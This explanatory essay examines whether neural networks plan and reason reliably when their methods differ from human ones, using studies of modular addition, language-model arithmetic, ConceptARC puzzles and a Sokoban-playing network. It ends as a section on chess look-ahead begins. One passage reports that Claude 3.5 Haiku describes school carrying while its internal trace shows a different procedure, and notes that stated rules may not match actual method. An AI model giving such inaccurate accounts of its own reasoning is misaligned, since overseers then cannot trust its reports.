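# Whether neural networks can plan and reason over many steps reliably when their methods differ from ours

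## What planning, multi-step reasoning and reliability mean

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples how to turn an input into an output, rather than following rules that somebody wrote down. Some now work on problems that take many steps, such as finding routes, scheduling jobs, playing board games and proving theorems. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Reliability is the rate at which a system succeeds over a stated range of problems. A person's method is a fair guide to their reliability. A pupil who has shown sound working for three long sums will probably get the fourth one right. A network may reach the same three answers by a procedure no pupil would use, and we would then need other evidence to expect it to get the fourth one right.

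### Planning tasks

A planning task consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. For example, a truck must carry a package from Paris to London. A state is a full description of the situation, which here means which city the truck is in and whether the package is in Paris, in London or on the truck, so there are six states. The actions are loading, driving and unloading, and each has a precondition and an effect. Loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same city, and its effect is that the package is on the truck. Both start in Paris. The goal is any state with the package in London, wherever the truck is.

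Load, drive, unload is a plan. Drive, load, unload is not, because the truck arrives in London and finds no package there to load.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use a version of this example to separate a plan, the sequence of actions, from a planner, the algorithm that finds it. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models come with neither guarantee. Checking a plan is easy, though. A program can apply the actions one by one, confirm each precondition, and see whether the last state meets the goal, and it does this in the same way however the planner arrived at the plan. (It also passes wasteful plans. A truck that drives to London and back before loading still delivers the package, and finding the shortest plan is a harder problem.)

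A problem with six states is small enough to solve without a method. With ten cities, one truck and five packages, there are about 1.6 million states, since each package can be in any of the ten cities or on the truck. A planner for tasks of that size or larger needs some way to decide which actions to consider, and procedures can differ in how they do this.

Execution is carrying out the steps of a plan that is already known. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that books flights. Its plan might be to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews of every flight, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. Even if the plan is correct, the program may book the wrong flight because it misread one fare out of forty. Sinha and colleagues define a reasoning task as one that requires both planning the steps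 and executing them, and multi-step reasoning has the same meaning here. Someone solving a long problem must work out which intermediate results lead to the answer and get each of them right. Failures of planning and execution can look identical from the outside, and they overlap in practice. A planner that writes out a long plan has to track where everything is after each action, and a mistake in tracking spoils the plan.

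Recall is different from both. A system that has met the Paris to London task before can repeat "load, drive, unload" without planning anything. If the truck starts in Lyon, the repeated plan fails at its first action. Mistaking recall for planning is a serious risk with systems that learn from much of the internet, because their training examples may include published test questions, a problem known as data contamination. Corrêa and colleagues guard against it by generating new tasks and by obfuscating tasks, which means replacing every meaningful name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string so that the names provide no clues. A system can't solve new tasks by repeating a stored plan, but it can still reuse a stored recipe, such as "fetch the truck, then load, drive and unload". Human experts work from recipes too, so the important question is how wide a range of tasks the recipe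 can solve.

### The systems

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that the units are called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells, and that the strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. Activations are the numbers the units produce for a particular input, so they change with each input, while the weights of a trained network normally stay fixed. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. In a network that plays a board game, a forward pass might produce a move.

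In a language model, each pass through the network gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and updates those lists layer by layer. Each layer makes two updates. Attention moves information between positions, so that the numbers at the word "it" can take in something from the noun that "it" stands for. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a pair of additions. If h stands for the activations entering a layer, then

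h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the existing activations, so something an early layer computed can stay in them to the end, even if no later layer uses it.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Asked for 47 + 38, a model may produce "85" straight away, or it may first write that 7 and 8 make 15, so the 5 stays and the 1 carries. When it writes out the steps, it produces the answer over many forward passes, and later passes can use the intermediate results written by earlier ones. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They usually use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desirable outputs. In mathematics or programming, the reward can depend on whether the final answer passes a check. A language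 model's method can therefore lie in its activations and in the text it writes, and the text may not accurately describe what happens in the activations.

### Two ways to add

Suppose two procedures add whole numbers. The first uses the carrying method taught in schools. To add 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 85. The second uses a memorised table of 10,000 entries, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and finds 85 in row 47, column 38.

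A test of all 10,000 additions of one- and two-digit numbers can't distinguish a lookup table of the answers from the carrying procedure, because both get every sum right. The table has no entry for 247 + 138, but the procedure continues for one more column and gets 385.

In practice the difference may be harder to see, because a language model will usually produce some answer where a table would have no entry. Suppose someone using the table splits each number after the hundreds digit, looks up the two parts separately and writes the results side by side. For 247 + 138, the lookups are 2 + 1 = 3 and 47 + 38 = 85, which correctly gives 385. For 267 + 158, they are 3 and 125. Only two digits fit after the 3, so the user drops the 1 and writes 325 instead of 425. Over all pairs of three-digit numbers, this method is right 50.5 per cent of the time, and it fails exactly when the two-digit endings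 add up to 100 or more. An examiner who tried only three or four sums could miss the fault.

The table is an example of a shortcut, a procedure that gives right answers on familiar inputs by using a cue that may not hold on others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which sorts the rules a network might learn by how widely they work. Some rules fit only the training examples. Others, including shortcuts and the rule the designer intended, also fit new examples drawn in the same way. In the paper's illustration, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of a picture, and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape or by position and give the same answers on every such picture. The two rules give different answers only on pictures made differently, such as one with a star in a moon's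 corner.

Such a change is a distribution shift, a difference between the problems a system was trained or tested on and those it is later given. Three-digit sums are a distribution shift for the table, but carrying handles them the same way with more steps.

An unfamiliar method is not necessarily a shortcut. Computer chips add in binary, which hardly anyone does by hand, and they get three-digit sums right. A shortcut can also be adequate, since a shop where no price or running total ever reaches 100 could use the table indefinitely. But the answers alone do not show which kind of procedure produced them. Barez and colleagues point out that two neural networks with identical outputs may perform very different computations, one relying on features that hold widely and the other on a brittle correlation.

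### Reading activations and changing them

When tests cannot show which of two procedures a network uses, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from the network's activations. To look for carrying, a researcher would run the network on thousands of sums, record the activations h at some layer, label each sum by whether its units column produces a carry, and fit weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the label. If the probe does well on new sums, the activations contain enough information to tell whether there is a carry.

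A probe's accuracy at detecting carries does not show that the network itself carries. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that the probe and the network are trained separately, so the network need not use the information the probe finds. For example, a network that adds only by looking up answers in a table must still represent the two units digits somehow to find the right entry. A probe that can read those digits can add them and check whether the total reaches ten, so it will report carries accurately even though the network never carries. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the real one does, which shows how much of the accuracy is due to the probe's own flexibility. This helps establish what the activations contain, but not whether the network uses it.

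Finding that out requires a causal intervention, which means changing an internal activation to see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. One way is to copy activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher could take the part of the activations that the probe identified as the carry in a run on 47 + 38 and copy it into a run on 41 + 32, changing nothing else. The sum 41 + 32 is 73 and involves no carry, so if the network adds the copied carry to the tens column, its answer should change to 83. That answer would be good evidence of carrying, especially since nobody would otherwise expect that particular error.

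Another way is to delete the information. If the probe reads the carry along a direction w in the space of activations, subtracting (h·w / ‖w‖²) w from h removes whatever h contains along that direction. If the network then makes mistakes in addition, the deleted part mattered. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour does not prove the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy or have another route to the answer. Deletion can also cause errors by damaging neighbouring information. A convincing account of a network's method therefore usually combines several interventions with a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong.

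### Reliability

Engineers define reliability for specific conditions. The US standards institute NIST adopts an international definition in which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For a system that solves problems, those conditions include the problems it is given. Saying that a system is correct 99 per cent of the time therefore means little without a stated range of problems, such as sums of two-digit numbers. The table and the carrying procedure are equally reliable over that range, but their reliability differs greatly over a wider one.

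Even when the range is stated, an average can hide which problems a system fails on. On a test of 1,000 sums, 950 with two digits and 50 with three, the plain table would score 95 per cent. It would get every two-digit sum right and every three-digit sum wrong, whereas a reader might infer from the score that it makes occasional slips on sums of either kind. In an office where half the sums have three digits, the same table would be right only 50 per cent of the time.

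Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to average accuracy on similar grounds, because it cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. One of their remedies is to run every task several times, find the success rate p for each, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A system that always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth scores 1, while one that succeeds on every task four times in five scores 0.36. Both have an average accuracy of 80 per cent. Because the measure counts consistent failure as highly as consistent success, it has to be read alongside the success rates. Rabanser and colleagues also ask whether performance survives small changes in wording or tools, whether a system's stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures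 do.

A high average therefore doesn't show consistent success on each kind of problem. Consistent success is much harder to establish, because someone first has to know what the kinds are. The obvious way to divide up sums is by digits and carries, but when a network's method is unknown, the kinds that matter may be ones no person would think of, just as an examiner who had never heard of the table would have no particular reason to try 267 + 158.

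People usually hand a task to a system because of its past results, but the next task is seldom quite like the earlier ones. Those results are a good guide if the system's method also covers the new task. If the system looked up its answers in a table, they are almost no help in predicting how it will do, and a wrong answer will look just like the earlier right ones.

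## How networks reach the same answers by different procedures

Two networks can learn the same sums from the same examples but compute them in different ways. The best understood case is modular addition, in which counting starts again after a fixed number, as it does on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 numbers. There are only 3,481 possible sums, so a test can cover them all, and networks using quite different procedures scored 100 per cent.

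### Clock and Pizza

Many of these networks learn to arrange the numbers in a circle. Each number has its own list of learned values, called an embedding, and the circle appears when researchers plot the embeddings along the directions in which they vary most. With p numbers on the circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k sets the spacing. On an ordinary clock p is 12 and k is 1, so each number is 30 degrees on from the last. The coordinates of a are

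(cos wa, sin wa)

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described the Clock procedure, which adds the two angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Every candidate answer c then gets a score, and the network picks the candidate with the highest one:

Clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

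The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The Pizza procedure never adds the angles. It starts from the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4, and their halfway points all lie on the line from the centre towards 2. The pair 10 and 6 also adds up to 4. Its halfway point is on the same line but on the other side of the centre, towards 8. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre, and the network has to find the line nearest to the halfway point, much as one might ask which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. In symbols, the halfway point is

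cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second bracket gives the direction of the line, at half the angle of the sum. The network still has to double that angle and ignore which side of the centre the point is on. Absolute values do both jobs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

This is the Clock score multiplied by an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are, which causes problems when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to it the factor falls to about 0.03, and the right answer scores only slightly higher than the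 wrong ones.

Using several circles with different spacings removes the weakness, since two numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting circles from a trained Pizza network. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle left, 91.4 per cent with three, and 100 per cent with all six.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of network by looking for places where their formulas give different results, since a probe that reads each number's position on the circle would succeed on both. One difference is in the score of the correct answer, c = a + b. The Clock score is 1 for every pair, while the Pizza score varies with the distance between a and b. Their measure, called distance irrelevance, takes the typical spread of correct-answer scores among pairs the same distance apart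 and divides it by the spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that distance explains almost all the variation in scores, which suggests Pizza. The measure was 0.17 for a network with its attention fixed at a constant and 0.85 for a standard transformer.

The two procedures also respond differently to small changes in the inputs. Pizza begins by averaging the two embeddings, so a small change to the first has the same effect as an identical change to the second. Clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The effects of changing the first and second embeddings had a similarity of 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in the standard one. When only one circle remained, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's outputs, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

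The design of the network has a strong influence on which procedure it learns. Attention can multiply two inputs together, which Clock needs, while the ordinary layers easily produce absolute values. Zhong and colleagues mixed a learned attention pattern M with a constant pattern J,

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

and trained networks with α anywhere from 0 to 1. Networks with strong attention (high α) mostly learned Clock and those with weak attention mostly learned Pizza, with a sharp change between them. Making the network wider moved the change to a higher α, so a wide network needed stronger attention before it learned Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable and does little for attention.

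Some networks seemed to run both procedures at once, and most ran neither. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. The rest used lines, twisted curves and other shapes, and the study did not explain how they added.

### How language models add

Language models learn addition from text without a designed curriculum. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Each model had to give its answer as a single token, without writing out any steps. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

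Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a position on a line combined with positions on four circles. Going once round a circle takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps of counting. The ten-step circle gives the last digit, so 36 and 56 share a place on it, and the two-step circle separates odd from even. The line gives a rough sense of size. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. Written out, the activations for a number a are approximately

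C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a fitted matrix C that places these nine values among the model's thousands of activations.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by replacing activations. If the model was working on 12 + 59, for example, they would replace its activations for 12 with the fitted helix for 36 and measure how much the score for 95 rose. In GPT-J the average rise was 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the complete activations for the replacement number. Removing only the helix did about as much damage as removing everything the layer held about the number.

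Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention in the middle layers moves the helices for a and b to the last position in the text. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. They take this to be the Clock procedure applied to ordinary numbers. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so its use of the trigonometric identities remains a hypothesis.

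Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), by contrast, examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they describe a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each slightly raise the score of the correct answer. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another might activate whenever the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest.

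Nikankin and colleagues found that around 200 neurons in each of Llama3-8B's later layers, about 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a recognisable rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. No single rule was essential, because other rules still contributed to the right answer.

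Much of the evidence for these two accounts is compatible, even though they differ on whether the model uses an algorithm. Numbers pass between layers as a helix, and individual neurons apply heuristics to them. For example, a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 is following a heuristic, and it does so using the ten-step circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of waves with the helix's four periods, and the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance when these descriptions replaced the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features matter but consider them only part of the explanation, because neurons also respond to ranges and other patterns.

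The main disagreement is over the step that nobody has isolated. The model may actually multiply coordinates, or many heuristic neurons may together produce much the same result. The method could also vary between models. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified methods.

### Tracing 36 + 59

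In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, computes a single sum. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing the neurons of the MLPs with 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They could then trace which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or activating features in the original model. The same method found signs that the model picks a line's rhyming word before writing the line.

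The trace for 36 + 59 shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other determines its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Neither gives the exact answer alone, but if the estimate places the sum between 91 and 99 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it did the sum, however, the model describes the school method of carrying. People explain addition this way, so a model that learned from their explanations could give the same one regardless of what its activations had done.

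The two paths look like a simpler version of what the other studies found, with the line on the helix giving the size and the ten-step circle giving the last digit. They also suggest that a poor estimate of the size should leave the last digit right and the tens wrong, and GPT-J does make this mistake. Among its wrong answers that were numbers, 46 per cent were too low by ten and 28 per cent too high by ten. Forgotten carries don't seem to explain the low answers, which Kantamneni and Tegmark found were no more common when the units added up to more than ten. They trace the errors to the final stage, where numbers ten away from the right answer also receive high scores.

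The evidence from Haiku is limited. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, that the examples they publish are the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The trace shows that this procedure exists in the model, but not how often the model relies on it for other sums.

### Stated rules on visual puzzles

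Differences in procedure also appear outside arithmetic. In each ConceptARC puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The designers built every puzzle around a simple idea such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three reasoning models to state their rule along with their answer, then judged by hand whether the rule captured the intended idea. They compared the models' rules with rules people had written in an earlier study.

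OpenAI's o3 model got 75.6 per cent of 480 test grids right, and people got 73 per cent. The rules behind their correct answers differed more than their scores. An unintended rule fits all the examples but misses the intended idea, while an incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

| Rules behind correct answers (%) | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
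| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came from unintended or incorrect rules, compared with 19 per cent of Claude's and 7 per cent of people's. The human figure is the least certain, because many participants wrote something too vague to judge. Excluding those answers raises it to 9 per cent. If all of them came from unintended or incorrect rules, it would be 26 per cent, close to the figure for o3, though that seems unlikely. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because they saw coloured pictures, whereas the models received grids of digits, and some of the models' rules exploited the digits. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break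 ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

Another puzzle involved finding the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, and Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule would fail on a similar stack if the bottom shape were the densest, but the fault stays hidden because the rule works for every example and test grid in the puzzle.

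Haiku's account of carrying gives reason to doubt that a model's stated rule is the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that rule and answer agreed in more than 92 per cent of cases for each of the three models on text grids. This rules out a careless mismatch but doesn't show that the models used those rules, since the carrying Haiku described also gives 95 for 36 + 59. The stated rules are better evidence of which rules a model can formulate than of how it reached its answer. They also vary between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tests three times, the model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55 per cent of cases.

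More test grids make hidden faults easier to find. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of puzzles and all ten in 23 per cent. In 70 per cent of puzzles, then, it solved some grids but not others, so a test with a single grid could have made it look as if it applied the right rule reliably. The model may have used faulty rules or made mistakes in applying good ones, and Beger and colleagues found cases of both.

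Qwen seems to represent something general about the puzzles. Its activations group puzzles by the operation they require, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the grids look different. Mondorf and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational, because they did not intervene on the activations.

### From different to unreliable

The Pizza networks, like computer chips that add in binary, show that a strange method can be reliable. They add by finding halfway points on six circles, which hardly anyone would do, yet the method is right for every sum in its range. The formula also identifies the pairs of numbers most likely to cause problems, which most people could not do for their own arithmetic.

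An unfamiliar method can even work better for a network. The obvious alternative to the helix is to place numbers along a line and add their positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with GPT-J's own representation of numbers, which follows a straight line very closely. For sums with answers up to 100, adding along the line was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Small errors in position on the line are enough to make the answer wrong, and the helix's circles help to correct them.

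Knowing the general type of procedure a network uses is not enough to determine how reliable it is. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the Clock procedure to all three of their models, whose accuracy ranged from 77 to 98 per cent. The reliability of the bag of heuristics is even harder to judge from its description. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems that too few of its rules covered, but the problems it got wrong had more applicable rules on average than those it got right. The errors were better explained by the rules giving slightly less total support to the correct answer, which is hard to foresee without running the model. All these results concern numbers that fit in a single token. GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so even a full account of how it adds 36 and 59 might not apply to 236 and 459.

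People use different methods too. Someone adding 47 and 38 may carry, or may add 40 and subtract 2, and both methods work for whole numbers of any size. On the puzzles, people got about a quarter of the grids wrong, and they reached some of their correct answers using rules the designers had not intended. But Beger and colleagues found that people's unintended rules still tended to mention objects and shapes, while such words became less common in the models' unintended rules. A person would probably find it easier to guess where a rule about shapes will fail than where a rule about the digits that stand for colours will fail.

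## Planning learned by networks that play games

Games require a sequence of actions, unlike adding numbers or completing grids. They suit research well because their rules are exact and a network can practise on millions of positions. Researchers have worked out much of how one small network solves a box-pushing puzzle, but they know less about the larger networks that play chess and Go.

### A network that learned Sokoban

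In Sokoban, a player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner can't be moved again, and one careless push can make the level impossible to solve. Someone who always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will often get stuck.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in algorithm for trying out moves in advance. Each level of the game was a ten-by-ten grid with four boxes and walls around the edge. At each step, the network received a picture of the level and chose a direction to move. It earned points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and lost a little with every step. Training made moves more likely if they had led to a better score than expected.

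The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. It is also recurrent, so it keeps its activations from one move to the next and can continue a calculation while it plays. After a billion steps of practice, it solved 99 per cent of new levels. Three networks whose designs imitated planning algorithms solved 56, 57 and 84 per cent. But a large network with no memory from one move to the next solved 96 per cent, so the solve rate alone is weak evidence of planning.

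Two further results are harder to explain without planning. Guez and colleagues tested the network on levels with up to seven boxes, though it had trained only on levels with four, and its performance fell by just 3.5 per cent. They also made it process the same picture several times before its first move, which improved its performance on levels of medium difficulty by about 5 per cent. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and measured a gain of 4.7 per cent from six waiting steps (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Looking up the same entry in a table six times would not improve the answer, so the network seems to use the time to work something out.

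The network also gains time during ordinary play. Near the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. The delay can prevent a bad push. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

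### How the network builds a plan

Using a probe on the network's activations at each square, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict which direction a box would leave that square, with over 90 per cent accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that they could read the plan directly from individual parts of the network, without a probe.

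Each of the three layers stores its activations as 32 grids, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels, which represent future movements of the boxes or the player. In a channel for pushing right, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will later move right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps from about 10 to 50 ahead, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

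The network draws these arrows with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A kernel computes each square's new number from the old numbers on that square and its neighbours. If a box stands on square 1 of a clear row and its target is square 6, the correct plan has an arrow pointing right on each of squares 1 to 5.

The network builds a path from both ends. One set of kernels detects boxes and targets in the picture and places the first arrows next to them, here on squares 1 and 5. Other kernels extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. After one extension there are arrows on squares 1, 2, 4 and 5, and after a second the two halves meet on square 3. Further kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path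 continues straight for as long as possible.

Walls put negative numbers into the path channels, and these numbers stop paths from running through the walls. The kernels that extend a path also carry the negative numbers back along it, which erases a path that has reached a dead end. In one 20-by-20 level, the path from the target went straight through a junction, met a wall, turned, and met another wall. The negative numbers spread back and weakened this route, and the path then took the other way out of the junction, which led to the box.

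Different directions on the same square also compete. A box may be able to reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right. The network starts to plan both paths, but the short-range channels for different directions suppress each other, so a slightly stronger direction soon eliminates the other. The long-range channels don't suppress each other in this way, which preserves plans for later moves. The remaining directions pass to channels for the player's own path, and then to a few channels that hold only the next move.

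Leaving out many details, one update of the push-right channel R at square x of a row has roughly the form

new R(x) = a R(x) + b R(x − 1) + c R(x + 1) − d Wall(x) − e Other(x)

where the letters a to e are positive weights. The b term extends a path forwards and the c term extends it backwards. Wall(x) is 1 at a wall and 0 elsewhere, and Other(x) is the strength of the competing directions at x.

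This method is related to bidirectional search, a standard technique in computer science that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. A person could follow the method with a pencil, but could hardly update every square of the board at once, as the network does.

### Testing the account

To check that the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Some of the difference could have come from the larger number of path channels, so they also tested a random set of 37 path channels. The solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent.

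The researchers then rewrote the plan at 10,000 points in play by changing the numbers in one group of channels to make the player take a different move. They counted a success at each point if they could make the player take at least one alternative move.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, final stage | 99.7 |
| Next-move channels, earlier stage | 98.9 |
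| Box and player path channels together | 88.1 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
| Player path channels | 53.2 |
| Activations picked out by the 2024 probe for boxes | 82.5 |
| Activations picked out by the 2024 probe for the player | 20.7 |

The score for the player's path channels is low partly because the test included moments when the player was pushing a box, during which these channels have no effect. It is still far above the score for the corresponding probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also relied on channels that merely vary with the plan, the weakness of probes that Belinkov described.

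In a separate test of the pruning, the researchers changed the negative numbers at a dead end to positive ones, and the network kept a path that ran straight through the wall. In cases drawn from 512 levels, this change prevented the network from abandoning a path 85.1 per cent of the time when made in the long-range channels and 48.9 per cent of the time when made in the short-range channels. The short-range figure is probably lower because negative numbers there also help the network choose between directions and avoid bad pushes.

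To test the network on larger boards, the researchers replaced its last layers, which accept only ten-by-ten boards, with a simple probe that reads off the next move. The network could then solve a plain zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 squares wide, but it failed from 16 onwards, however long it waited. It failed because activations in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, and on a large board the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares.

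Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2. With no further training, the network solved zigzags up to 25 squares wide and a level of 40 squares by 40 that had defeated it before. Some invented numbers show how such a small change could do so much. If each extension passed on 80 per cent of the activation, only 3.5 per cent would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80 per cent to 96 per cent, which leaves 54 per cent after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112 per cent, so the activation would grow at every square. In the real network, a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on the large level while other activations changed chaotically. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, but its appendix supports 1.2.)

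Knowing the method was enough here to explain a class of failures and repair some of them, unlike in the studies of arithmetic heuristics.

### What remains unexplained

The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also do not know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, as it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason. Four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels, so the method is not unique to one training run. A network with a different design might still learn a different method.

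It is also unclear whether the network searches in the usual sense of comparing several plans and picking the one with the highest value. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of such a comparison, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. In 2025 they argued that the strength of a path's activation partly serves as a measure of its value. This measure is strange because the training penalised every step, yet the path channels don't record how long a path is. The network usually chooses shorter paths because they connect first.

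Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that the network takes whichever path connects first. They inserted two unfinished paths into the network, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. Taking the first path to connect normally yields the shortest path, because paths normally start growing at the same time and at the same speed.

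### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Many strong game programs, including the chess program Leela Chess Zero, combine a network with a separate search program. The search program uses the rules to try out sequences of moves and runs the network repeatedly to judge the resulting positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network without the search program. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each legal move in a single forward pass, and it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess this way. Any look-ahead therefore had to take place within the network's 15 layers, although the network had learned from games that an earlier version played with search.

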